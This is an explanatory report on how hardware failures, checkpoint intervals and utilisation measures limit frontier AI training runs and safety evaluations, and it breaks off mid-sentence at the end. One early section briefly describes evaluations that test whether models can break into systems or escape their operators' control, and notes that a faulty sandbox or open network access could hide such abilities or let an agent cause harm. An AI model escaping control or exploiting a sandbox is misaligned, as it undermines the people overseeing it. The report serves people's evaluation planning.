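# How hardware failures and utilisation limit frontier AI training runs and safety evaluations

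## What a training run and an evaluation campaign need from a cluster

Developers train the largest AI models on clusters of tens of thousands of specialised chips, which have to work in step for weeks or months. Some of this computing power is wasted because machines break down, jobs restart and repeat lost work, and even working chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips. Developers also need chips to test their models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and how much testing they can do depends partly on how much hardware is free.

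### How a cluster trains a model

A large language model uses a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Training improves these numbers over many repeated steps. In each training step, the cluster runs a batch of text through the model, compares the predictions with the real continuation, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error (the gradient), and adjusts every parameter slightly. For the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, each step processed about 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

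That is far too much for one chip. Training this model took about 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, the chip Meta used, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, according to *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 1,200 years. The model also would not fit in the chip's memory, because 405 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 810 gigabytes and an H100 holds 80. So developers buy accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs) in bulk and split both the model and the text between them.

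In Meta's Llama 3 cluster, each server held eight GPUs, each rack held two servers, 192 racks formed a pod of 3,072 GPUs, and eight pods formed the cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta cluster spread over several buildings. A message between racks in the same zone took seven times as long as one within a rack, and a message between buildings took thirty times as long. Engineers therefore keep the GPUs that exchange data most often close together.

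Frontier training runs usually divide the cluster into data-parallel replicas, groups of accelerators that each hold a full copy of the model and train on their own share of the data. In one stage of Llama 3's training, 16,384 GPUs formed 128 replicas of 128 GPUs each. The GPUs in a replica hold different layers of the model or different slices of the same layer. Each replica computes a gradient from its share of the data. GPUs in matching positions across the replicas then add their gradients together and apply the same total, which keeps all copies of the model identical. This training is synchronous, meaning no GPU can start the next step until that sum is complete.

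This is also why one failed chip can idle thousands. If a GPU fails in the middle of a step, its group cannot deliver its part of the gradient, the sum never completes, and every other chip in the job waits. The remaining GPUs cannot simply continue without it. Salpekar and colleagues explain that the software that moves gradients between GPUs typically needs a complete list of members when it starts, so after a failure all of them have to rebuild their connections. Schedulers, the programs that assign chips to jobs, also work on an all-or-nothing basis. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* that the failure of a single task can force the scheduler to reallocate the entire job.

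A bad cable or network card can stop a job just as a failed GPU can, and some faults slow the job without stopping it. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software for communication between GPUs, warns of components that keep running at reduced speed. Since a synchronous step lasts as long as its slowest participant, one such component can slow the whole cluster for thousands of steps while every machine appears to be up. Outright failures are easier to notice, but they are frequent. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues had one about every 18 minutes.

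A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state from which a job can resume, so that a failure doesn't wipe out the run. It holds the model's weights, the job's position in the training data, and the records that the optimiser, the routine that decides how far to move each parameter, keeps for every parameter. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the size of a full checkpoint for a model of 501 billion parameters as 7.7 terabytes, or about 15 bytes per parameter. The weights alone take two bytes per parameter at the precision the model mostly computes in, or about an eighth of the full file. People who only want to test the model need only the weights, and they often use "checkpoint" to mean just the version of the model under test.

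Suppose a job on 10,000 GPUs fails 20 minutes after its last checkpoint, and it takes 10 minutes to find the fault, bring in a replacement machine and load the saved state. Those 10 minutes are the restart overhead. The cluster must then repeat the 20 minutes of training it had not saved, so the failure uses up half an hour on every GPU, or 5,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU occupied for one hour). Writing a checkpoint can also briefly hold up training, even when nothing fails.

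### What evaluations and red-team runs consume

A safety evaluation is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The tasks may test whether a model can break into a computer system, escape its operators' control or help someone make a biological weapon. One try at one task is an attempt (papers on training call it a rollout), and one pass through all the tasks is a sweep. Models answer with some randomness, so testers often run several attempts at each task. A "pass@5" score counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

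In a red-team run, people or another model repeatedly try to elicit dangerous or forbidden behaviour from the model under test. The attacker has no fixed list of questions and can read each reply before choosing the next move. The run produces examples of bad behaviour, rather than the success rate on known tasks that an evaluation produces. If it finds none, it produces a record of how much searching was done, which is reassuring only to the extent that the search was hard.

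Testing can start long before a model is finished, because the weights in any checkpoint already form a working model. An early test may reveal a dangerous ability while there is still time to change course, but it needs repeating because further training can alter the result. Another natural time to test is before the developer's own staff start using the model, possibly on the company's code and servers and before any outsider has seen it. A third is at release. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as requiring a full risk-management process around major deployment decisions, such as a release on the EU market or a significant update to an existing model. A developer that tests at all of these points has to run its full set of evaluations at least three times, and more if it tests several intermediate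 checkpoints.

The most obvious need in an evaluation is compute for inference, which means running a trained model to get answers from it. How much inference a task needs depends on how hard the testers try. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that signatories to the EU code are expected to use methods that minimise the risk of underestimating the model and that match what a potential misuser could manage. Its examples include giving the model more computation per answer, better tools, and a better scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act). They also include fine-tuning, which is brief extra training, so a thorough evaluation may need some training compute too.

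Tasks in which the model acts on a computer also need sandboxes, which are isolated machines that the testers discard after each attempt. Sandboxes run mostly on ordinary processors and can be hard to make reliable. Reflection AI's first isolation software had compatibility limits and subtle bugs that affected a growing subset of tasks, including some external benchmarks, so the company moved those tasks to a type of virtual machine closer to real Linux. A model that fails because of a faulty sandbox may look less capable, and so safer, than it is. The sandbox also has to control network access, since an agent with an open connection can harm systems outside the test.

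A person, a program or a model then has to grade the results. A short program can check whether the model retrieved a hidden password, but judging whether a page of laboratory advice would help a poisoner takes an expert or a second model, which also uses inference. An automated red-team run may use an attacker model, a target model and a grader model at once. Staff build the tasks, repair the scaffold and read the transcripts, and adding chips does not speed up their reading. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists qualified evaluation teams and adequate evaluation resources as separate standards in its example of a safety framework.

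Hardware faults do much less damage in an evaluation campaign than in training. Attempts at tasks do not depend on one another, so a broken server interrupts only the attempts running on it. Reflection AI dealt with the same kind of failure during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. When an inference server failed, the system replaced it while the trainer kept running, and the interrupted attempts restarted from their original prompts.

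Evaluations that need inference chips and sandboxes may have to compete with reinforcement learning for both. Pretraining on text, the first stage of training, competes less with them because it has little use for sandboxes. About four-fifths of the hardware in Reflection AI's reinforcement learning run did inference, and the company's sandbox service supplied both training and evaluations, although its routing rules could send them to different groups of machines.

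### The useful-compute identity

How long a training run holds its chips, and so how long they are unavailable for anything else, follows from a single product:

**useful compute = number of chips × peak speed × MFU × effective training time × elapsed time**

Useful compute is the arithmetic that goes into the finished model. The number of chips includes only the accelerators working on the job. Spares kept for breakdowns add to the cost but aren't counted here. Peak speed is the theoretical maximum of one chip, in operations per second. It differs by numerical precision, so the formula must use the same peak that was used to calculate the MFU.

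Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the arithmetic per second that the model's training requires, divided by the chips' theoretical peak. Chips sometimes calculate the same intermediate result twice to save memory, and MFU excludes the second calculation. Effective training time is the share of wall-clock time, from the start of the run to its end, spent on training progress that is kept. It excludes restarts and any work that the job later has to repeat.

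A 60-day run on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second (close to an H100), performs about 1.9 × 10^25 useful operations if MFU is 40% and effective training time is 90%. That is 36% of what the chips could do in theory. Because the factors multiply, raising MFU from 40% to 44% gains as much as raising effective training time from 90% to 99%. An effective training time of 99% would take near-perfect reliability, whereas an MFU of 44% would still leave more than half of the chips' capacity unused. But Llama 3's reported MFU was only 38–43%, even after careful tuning.

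Some published MFU figures are averages over a period that includes stoppages, so using them in the formula counts the downtime twice. In the example above, MFU averaged over the full 60 days would be 36%. A planner who multiplied that by 90% again would conclude that the job needed almost 67 days.

A figure's label does not reliably show which lost time it includes. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster reinforcement learning, reports a "trainer active MFU" that includes time the trainer spends idle, waiting for new attempts to learn from. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, counts too little time when it measures MFU on TPUs, because it includes only the time in which the chips were executing the model's arithmetic. MFU then misses a pause of a few milliseconds for the network, and so does effective training time, since the job is still making progress. Reflection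 AI counts the stoppage itself against effective training time, which it calls goodput, but counts the slow period after each restart against MFU, which lowered its pretraining MFU from 21% to 18%. Writers on reliability often restate downtime as a loss of MFU, as Epoch AI and *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on fast recovery, both do. Any of these conventions can work, provided that the two factors together cover all the lost time and count none of it twice.

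### Three figures that all pass for "utilisation"

An operator who says that a cluster is 95% utilised usually means that the scheduler has assigned 95% of its chips to jobs. This share is called occupancy, and it is not a term in the identity. In *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, a study of Google's TPUs, Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2026) call it a myth that high occupancy guarantees productive work. A chip can be assigned to a job and still be waiting for data or running badly written code. All the chips in a synchronous job also stay allocated during a restart, when none of them is training.

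Suppose one job holds 9,500 of a cluster's 10,000 chips for a full day, so occupancy is 95%. The job loses four hours to a failure, the restart and repeated work, which puts effective training time at 83%. In the other 20 hours it does 40% of the arithmetic its chips could do at their peak, so its MFU is 40%. Multiplying the three gives just under 32% of what the cluster could have done in theory. Someone could correctly quote any of these four figures as the cluster's utilisation that day.

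Wongpanich and colleagues break down efficiency across Google's machines in much the same way. Their first factor is stricter than occupancy because it counts chips only while a job has all the chips it needs at once. A job that has received 900 of the 1,000 chips it requested raises occupancy but makes no progress. The second factor is the share of that time in which the job makes progress that is saved in a checkpoint. The third compares the program's ideal running time with its actual running time, so it is similar to MFU.

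Definitions of effective training time vary. Kokolis and colleagues' effective training time ratio (ETTR) includes the time a job spends queueing for chips, which makes sense on a research cluster that many teams share. Google's second factor covers only the time after the job has its chips. If a run waits a day for a free slot and then trains without a fault, the wait lowers its ETTR but does not affect Google's figure.

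## Measuring how often a training cluster fails

The time a run loses to restarts and repeated work depends first on how often the job stops. Operators can work this out from the job's log. They count the unplanned interruptions and leave out planned ones, such as firmware upgrades. Dividing the job's running time by that count gives the mean time to failure (MTTF), the average time the job runs before something unexpectedly stops it. Large jobs fail more often than small ones, so a comparison between clusters needs a figure that allows for size:

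**GPU-hours per failure = number of GPUs × running time in hours ÷ unplanned interruptions**

### Llama 3 as a worked example

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Of these, 47 were planned, either for automated maintenance or so that operators could change the configuration or the dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, which works out to one failure about every 3.1 hours. On 16,384 GPUs, that is about 50,000 GPU-hours per failure, or nearly six years of running for a single GPU.

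This calculation uses elapsed time, including restarts, so it slightly overstates the running time between failures. Meta kept effective training time above 90%, so correcting for this would reduce the 3.1 hours by less than a tenth. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping jobs running through interruptions, gives 2.7 hours for the same job, probably because it includes planned stops. The unplanned count is the useful one for deciding how often to save a checkpoint, because operators can save the job's state just before a planned stop. The distinction between planned and unplanned stops is not always clear, though. Meta's 419 unplanned stops include 32 for unplanned maintenance on individual servers.

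The time between failures can be much shorter or longer than the 3.1-hour average. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance that the job runs for *t* hours without one is e^(−t/MTTF). On that assumption, the Llama 3 run had a 28% chance of failing within an hour of any restart and about an 8% chance of running for eight hours without a failure. Chance also affects the count of 419 failures, which has a margin of error of about 10% either way. This puts the MTTF between 2.8 and 3.4 hours.

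The paper's breakdown of causes contains an error. It attributes 148 of the 419 interruptions to faulty GPUs and gives this share as 30.1%, but it works out to 35.3%. The count is more likely to be right than the percentage, because the counts for all the causes add up to 419. The paper's figure of 58.7% for all GPU problems is also affected, because it is the sum of the printed percentages. The counts give 268 interruptions, or 64%.

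### Projecting to a larger cluster

A single failure stops a synchronous job, so doubling the number of GPUs, with their servers and cables, should double the number of failures and halve the MTTF. Dividing the measured GPU-hours per failure by the number of GPUs in another cluster gives a projected MTTF for that cluster. At Llama 3's rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 30 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, cites an estimate by Erben and colleagues that also works out to half an hour.

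The projection assumes that failures are independent, that they occur at a constant rate, and that the rate per GPU is the same in the larger cluster. Kokolis and colleagues tested it on 11 months of data from two of Meta's research clusters, covering 4 million jobs and over 150 million GPU-hours on A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100. They looked at jobs on more than 128 GPUs and counted a failure if a server stopped responding, or if the job failed within minutes of a serious alarm from an automatic hardware check. The larger Meta cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller had 2.34. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 29,500 and 82,000 GPU-hours per failure.

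On the larger cluster, the projected MTTF closely matched the observed MTTF for jobs on 4 to 512 servers, or up to 4,096 GPUs. Kokolis and colleagues then used that cluster's failure rate to project an MTTF of 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs and 0.23 hours, or 14 minutes, for 131,072. The second projection is for a job 32 times as large as any they had checked. The smaller cluster's failure rate would give 5 hours for 16,384 GPUs. Operators replaced GPUs about three times as often on the larger cluster as on the smaller one, and the researchers suggest that the larger cluster's workloads may have been harder on its GPUs.

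The rate also changed a lot over time. On the larger cluster, its 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. At those rates, a 16,384-GPU job would fail every 4.7 hours at best and every 40 minutes at worst. A bug in the GPU driver caused many of the failures in late 2023, and faulty network links on a few servers caused a spike in mid-2024. Some of the increases appeared only because engineers had added health checks that caught previously uncounted failures. A planner who has only one month's rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

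Kokolis and colleagues give an MTTF of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, which doesn't fit the study's other figures. A rate of 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days implies about 29 hours, and elsewhere they put the MTTF at around 10 hours for jobs four times as large. *TrainMover* quotes the 7.9 hours next to its figure of 2.7 hours for Llama 3, making a job with 16 times as many GPUs appear to fail only three times as often.

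Failures are not independent when operators keep returning a bad server to service. Kokolis and colleagues found 40 such servers, which they call lemon nodes. The 24 on the larger cluster made up 1.2% of its servers but affected 13% of daily jobs. Removing lemon nodes cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%. A failure count taken before their removal mostly reflects a few bad servers, and projecting it to a new, larger cluster assumes that cluster will have the same proportion of them.

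A fault in shared equipment, such as a power cut or a failed switch, may take down many servers at once but counts as one interruption. How often these faults happen depends on the design of the building and the network as well as on the number of GPUs. Newer machines may make it more common for many servers to go down together, because Kokolis and colleagues expected Nvidia's GB200 systems to be repaired by the rack rather than by the server. Other problems appear only at full size. Lablup describes a storage bottleneck that slowed a job on 60 servers but had not shown up in tests on two to four. Some software bugs stop a small job as often as a large one, so scaling their rate with the number of GPUs overstates the risk.

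### Meta's 32,000-GPU job and the 18-minute figure

A later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, as Salpekar and colleagues report. That works out at about 83,500 GPU-hours per failure, so each GPU was about 40% less likely to cause a stop than in the Llama 3 run. The job still failed about every 2.6 hours because it was twice as large. The causes had changed too:

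| Cause | Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | Later job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| PCIe devices (drives, GPUs and other parts on a server's internal connections) | not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
| Faulty GPU, other than memory | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
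| Operating system kernel fault | not listed | 39 (6%) |
| System reboot | not listed | 38 (6%) |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Solid-state drive | 3 (1%) | 30 (4%) |
| Other | 62 (15%) | 20 (3%) |
| **Total** | **419** | **678** |

Salpekar and colleagues credit the fall in faulty GPUs to fixes for particular faults and quicker removal of malfunctioning chips. They also note that memory has become the leading cause. Its share rose only because other failures fell faster. At the reported rate, 678 interruptions correspond to about 57 million GPU-hours, against 21 million for Llama 3, so memory failures per GPU-hour fell by about a fifth.

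Some rows describe symptoms rather than causes. A communication timeout means that a group of GPUs didn't finish a shared operation within a few minutes. The cause may be the network, a crashed program, or one GPU still waiting for its data.

The same paper reports one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, which is 2.8 times the rate per server on the 32,000-GPU job. With eight GPUs per server, 100,000 GPUs need 12,500 servers. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, they would have about 29 a day, or one every 50 minutes. One every 18 minutes is 80 a day. Salpekar and colleagues describe the 18-minute figure as an estimate in their introduction and as production data later on. They don't explain in the main text how they got it or why the rate per server should nearly triple.

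The figure may come from the older A100 study. Applying that study's rate of 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days to the 12,288 servers in Meta's test on about 98,000 GPUs gives one failure every 18.0 minutes. Neither paper makes this calculation, so the match could be a coincidence. A cluster that spans several buildings might in fact fail more often per server, since it needs more network equipment. But Meta's test at that size was short and measured recovery from a failure that the researchers caused on purpose, so it is weak evidence of how often failures occur naturally.

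Both 18 and 50 minutes are therefore best treated as projections, and a plan for a cluster this large should work with either. The paper's effective training time of 44% at this scale assumes a ten-minute recovery. With 50 minutes between failures, it would be 80%, which is a large enough difference to change the plan.

### Faults that leave the job running

A chip with a small defect may return a wrong answer without raising an error, so the job keeps running. This is called silent data corruption. In synchronous training, the wrong number can enter the shared gradient and reach every copy of the model. The corruption counts as an interruption only if someone notices it, perhaps because the model suddenly does worse on a test or its calculations stop producing valid numbers.

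Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions in this category to seven servers, in investigations that took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than ten million. The engineers identified the server that held those parameters and found the fault there. They also built a test that runs the same training steps several times on one server, with every source of randomness switched off. A healthy server produces an identical checkpoint each time, so any difference points to a fault.

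Llama 3's six cases of corruption amount to one every nine days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a paper on how permanent GPU faults affect training, cites a similar estimate from Google of one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. These figures count only detected corruption. The heavy load of training can also expose defects that a chip's factory tests missed, according to *LLM-PRISM*. Kokolis and colleagues rarely heard complaints about corruption from users of Meta's research clusters, but this is weak evidence that corruption was rare, because it produces no error message.

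Slow components are more common. Lablup cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which slow components affected 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed their completion by about 35% on average. It also cites Lin and colleagues, who found that slow workers affected 42.5% of jobs and wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. Lin and colleagues mostly blamed uneven division of the work and pauses while programs cleared unused memory, rather than broken hardware, so replacing a server won't fix these slowdowns.

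Heat can slow hardware, because hot GPUs lower their speed to avoid damage. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day, as midday temperatures rose. A single overheated GPU can slow training more, since all the others have to wait for it. The monitoring system in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), which ran on a cluster of 9,600 GPUs, detects an overheating GPU within 10 seconds and checks whether MFU has fallen at the same time. The system it replaced could detect the fall in MFU only after collecting data from several training steps.

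To find a slow GPU, Salpekar and colleagues measure how long each GPU spends in shared communication operations. The slow one usually has the lowest total, because it joins last, while the others are already waiting. The operators of Lablup's cluster had no measurements of speed at each step, so they spotted slow servers only by comparing whole training sessions. Three of the cluster's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times that operators left a server out of a large job, often because they suspected it was slow.

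While Kokolis and colleagues were setting up the larger A100 cluster, faulty network links cut its bandwidth by as much as 50–75%. They now use adaptive routing, in which switches send data around bad or crowded links.

Complete link failures seem to be much rarer than some estimates assume. *MCCL* cites an estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster would have its first failure within half an hour if each link between a server and the network lasted five years on average. With one link per GPU, that lifespan would mean about 480 link failures during the 54 days of Llama 3's training, but Meta recorded only 35 interruptions from switches and cables. Alibaba's experience is closer to Meta's. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on unstable network links, reports that 0.057% of Alibaba's links failed each month. At that rate, 100,000 links would produce a failure about every 13 hours.

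### New hardware

A failure rate measured on one generation of chips may not hold for the next. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a finding that H100s run less than a third as long between memory errors as A100s. But both of Meta's large training jobs had fewer failures per GPU-hour than its larger A100 cluster, so the chip's generation alone doesn't determine how reliable the whole system is.

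Lablup's data come from 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, from the newer Blackwell generation. Over 55 days in 2025, the cluster had 17 failure events, or about one per 39,000 GPU-hours. Five involved NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs in the same server. With only 17 events, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from one per 24,000 GPU-hours to one per 67,000, so it's unclear from these data whether B200s fail more or less often than H100s.

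The measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Not all of the 17 events stopped a job, and the GPU error codes that Lablup mainly relied on miss faults in network cards and optical cables. The training software separately recorded 23 abnormal endings in 1,294 hours of training on 60 servers, or one per 27,000 GPU-hours, although some of these may have been unrelated to hardware.

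*SIGMA* (2025), a Microsoft Research report on training with "early-life" accelerators from an unnamed maker, gives much higher rates. A cluster of more than 1,600 chips averaged 5.52 disruptions a day when it first entered service, or about one every 7,000 chip-hours. The existing monitoring didn't recognise some kinds of disruption. The table projects this and the other rates to two cluster sizes. The B200 and early-life figures may include events that didn't stop a job.

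| Cluster | GPU-hours or chip-hours per failure | MTTF at 16,384 chips | MTTF at 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, larger A100 cluster | 29,500 | 1.8 hours | 18 minutes |
| Meta, smaller A100 cluster | 82,000 | 5.0 hours | 49 minutes |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 50,700 | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Meta, 32,000-GPU job | 83,500 | 5.1 hours | 50 minutes |
| Lablup's B200 cluster | 39,100 | 2.4 hours | 23 minutes |
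| Microsoft, early-life chips | 7,000 | 25 minutes | 4 minutes |

The failure rate on Microsoft's cluster later fell. Many early jobs had failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often while they were still loading data or restoring a checkpoint, which suggested that some servers were already faulty when the job began. The team started testing each server before assigning it to a job. Between March and July 2025, the longest time a large job ran before failing rose from 24 hours to 80. The longest run depends partly on luck, but the team reports that the average also improved substantially. A planner who used the rate from the first weeks would have greatly overestimated the number of failures in the summer.

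## Choosing a checkpoint interval and counting the time lost

Frequent failures waste little of a run if each one loses little time, which depends partly on how often the job saves a checkpoint. *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) divides the running time of long supercomputer calculations into useful work, saving checkpoints, repeated work and restarts. The time spent on a training run can be divided in the same way.

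### The best interval between checkpoints

Let *c* be the time each save adds to the run, *t* the time between saves and *M* the MTTF, all in the same unit. Saving takes up a fraction c/t of the time. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, or t/2. One such loss every M adds a fraction t/(2M). The sum is:

**time lost to saving and repeated work = c/t + t/(2M)**

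A longer interval makes c/t smaller and t/(2M) larger. The slope of the sum is −c/t² + 1/(2M), and it reaches zero when:

**t = √(2cM)**

J. W. Young published this result in 1974 and Daly later refined it, so engineers call it the Young/Daly formula. At the best interval, saving and repeated work take equal time, and together they take up a fraction √(2c/M) of the run's time. Because of the square root, doubling the number of failures raises the loss by only 41%, and halving the loss requires saves to be four times as fast.

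Only the time a save holds up training belongs in c. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, note that on large systems a full save takes several minutes in the background but usually pauses the job for only seconds. Background saves can still slow training. In one measurement in *FFTrainer*, steps took seven times as long while a background save competed for the connection between the GPUs and the server's main memory. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, account for this by including part of the save's duration in c, for example half of it if training runs at half speed during the save.

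Epoch AI applied the formula to Llama 3. At 12 bytes per parameter, the model's checkpoint is about 4,860 gigabytes, and writing it to storage at two terabytes a second takes 2.43 seconds. With 16,384 GPUs and one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, M is about three hours. The best checkpoint interval is then just under 4 minutes, and 2.1% of the time is lost. Epoch AI equates this to a fall in MFU from 41% to about 40%.

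That calculation shows what the hardware allowed, but operators often save much less often. *FFTrainer* gives 30 minutes as the typical interval for large training jobs. With that interval, the Llama 3 job would lose about 8% of its time, nearly all of it to repeated work.

Small errors in the interval matter much less. Saving twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises the time lost by a quarter, from 2.1% to 2.6% in the Llama 3 case. A planner who misestimates the failure rate by a factor of three will choose an interval that is wrong by a factor of 1.7 and lose only about 15% more time than necessary.

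Lablup's data from 504 GPUs can be used to test the assumption that a failure destroys, on average, half a checkpoint interval of work. In one stage of training the interval was 2.2 hours, so the average loss should have been about 1.1 hours. Lablup measured 0.98 hours over 23 abnormal endings. The operators also appear to have saved checkpoints too rarely. At the best interval, saving and repeating lost work would take equal time, but with 56 hours between abnormal endings, repeated work took about 1.7% of the time and saving took less than 0.6%.

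The formula also assumes failures arrive at a constant rate. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues point out that real machines tend to fail more often early on, in which case the interval should grow as the run goes on. But they think a fixed interval based on the average failure rate is good enough in many cases.

If a fault isn't noticed immediately, any checkpoint saved in the meantime may contain the error. For a job that fails once an hour and takes one second to save, Saxena and colleagues calculate that the best checkpoint interval is 1.4 minutes if the system detects errors promptly, but slightly more than two minutes if detection takes two minutes. They recommend keeping more than one checkpoint, since even a quickly detected error can occur during a save and corrupt the newest copy. Silent data corruption took Meta's engineers hours or days to trace, so a job affected by it may have to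 restart from a checkpoint much older than its latest one.

### What the restart adds

Each failure also costs the restart overhead, *R*. This happens once every M, so the full loss is:

**time lost = c/t + t/(2M) + R/M**

R/M does not depend on the interval t, so only quicker restarts or fewer failures can reduce it. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on faster checkpointing, similarly gives the smallest possible loss as √(2c/M) + L/M, where L is the time needed to load a checkpoint.

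The usual derivation of the Young/Daly formula leaves out restart time. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues include it at first, then drop it by assuming that the interval is about ten times as long as either a save or a restart. That assumption was reasonable when saves took minutes and intervals took hours, but it fails for a job that saves every 4 minutes and takes 5 minutes to restart. The formula still gives a good interval in such cases, but not the total time lost.

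Suppose a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 30 minutes and each save still takes 2.5 seconds. The best interval is 95 seconds, and saving and repeated work together take about 5% of the time. A 10-minute restart after each failure takes another 33%. If the job fails every 18 minutes, saving and repeated work take about 7% and restarts take 56%.

Restarts can also take up a large share of the time on smaller clusters. *FFTrainer* calculates a 19% loss for a job that fails every three hours, as Llama 3's did. It assumes a checkpoint every 30 minutes and no time lost to saving, which implies a restart of about 24 minutes. Epoch AI's 2.1% loss is for almost the same failure rate. The difference comes entirely from *FFTrainer*'s longer checkpoint interval and its inclusion of restart time.

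### Why large jobs take longer to restart

Salpekar and colleagues timed each stage of a restart on Meta's clusters as the number of GPUs grew. The job first needs a replacement for the failed machine. Returning all its GPUs to the company's scheduling system and getting a new set can take up to five minutes. Keeping a few machines on standby removes most of the wait.

The GPUs then have to reconnect to one another. This took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, so the time grew almost twelvefold while the cluster grew sixfold. Meta had already customised the communication software to start faster. *FFTrainer* cites a standard setup that needed about 1,000 seconds to connect 2,048 GPUs.

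Starting the training program, checking the machines and loading the checkpoint took about the same time at every size. The first training step after a restart took up to several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step, because the program had to compile code and prepare the next batches of data. The length of this step varied a lot when the job had restarted with a completely new set of machines.

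Meta's restarts took up to 10 minutes in total at around 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues say they should ideally have repeated these measurements, because some stages vary so much, but that experiments of this size used too many resources. The growth in connection time is therefore based on single measurements, and another restart at the same size could take noticeably more or less than 10 minutes.

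Even before any of these stages, the software may have to wait to declare a failure, because a GPU that has stopped responding looks much like one that is late. *FFTrainer* gives a default wait of ten minutes for Nvidia's communication library, which avoids unnecessary restarts but would double the length of a ten-minute stoppage. Copying software to the replacement machine and installing it can also take minutes, according to the same paper. In standard training software, the replacement can't load its part of the model until the network connections are ready, so the delays add up.

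Effective training time made up 95–97% of Meta's production job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job failed about every 2.6 hours, so the 3–5% lost comes to 5–8 minutes per failure, including repeated work. This shows that ordinary checkpoints and restarts work well at that size.

Salpekar and colleagues calculated the 44% figure for 100,000 GPUs from a 10-minute restart that leaves 8 of every 18 minutes for training. Including the time spent saving checkpoints and repeating lost work would lower the result to about 38%, even at the best checkpoint interval. Their own system writes to permanent storage only every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, because it can usually recover a failed machine's state from other GPUs. An ordinary synchronous job that saved so rarely would have about a one-in-six chance of reaching its next checkpoint without a failure.

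### Formulas for short and long restarts

Subtracting R/M from 100% works well when failures are hours apart and restarts take minutes. When the two times are similar, the answer depends on whether M includes the restart and whether a second failure can interrupt it.

Kokolis and colleagues developed an estimator for ETTR, which includes queueing time, on Meta's A100 clusters. For a job that hardly has to queue, it reduces to:

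**ETTR ≈ 1 − (R + t/2) / M**

This estimator is valid only if R + t/2 is much smaller than M. It also leaves out the time spent saving, so c/t should be subtracted as well if saves pause training. At the failure rate of Meta's larger A100 cluster, a job on 4,096 GPUs has an M of 7.2 hours. If saves and restarts each take 5 minutes, the best interval is 66 minutes and the estimator gives 91%. Kokolis and colleagues report an average of about 0.9 for jobs of two days or more on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs. Their figure uses real failures and queueing times but assumes the same 5-minute saves and restarts and the best interval, so it only partly tests the estimator.

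Meta's 44% comes from the same kind of subtraction, used where the condition does not hold, since 10 minutes is not much smaller than 18. Saxena and colleagues avoid the problem by treating M strictly as running time and adding the restart after it. Their measure is availability, the share of elapsed time that goes into useful work:

**availability = (M − Mc/t) / (M + t/2 + R)**

The numerator is the running time between failures minus the time spent saving. The denominator is the full running time between failures plus half an interval of repeated work and the restart. The interval that maximises availability is t = c + √(2(M + R)c + c²), which is slightly longer than √(2cM). For a job with an M of one hour, a 30-second save (c) and a 16-minute restart (R), the best interval is 9.2 minutes instead of 7.7. The longer interval raises availability only from 70.3% to 70.4%, so either will do.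 The paper's availability formula is more useful than its interval formula, because it counts a long restart correctly if the job cannot fail while it is stopped.

Jobs can fail during a restart, though, and then the restart has to begin again. Daly's more exact formula includes this:

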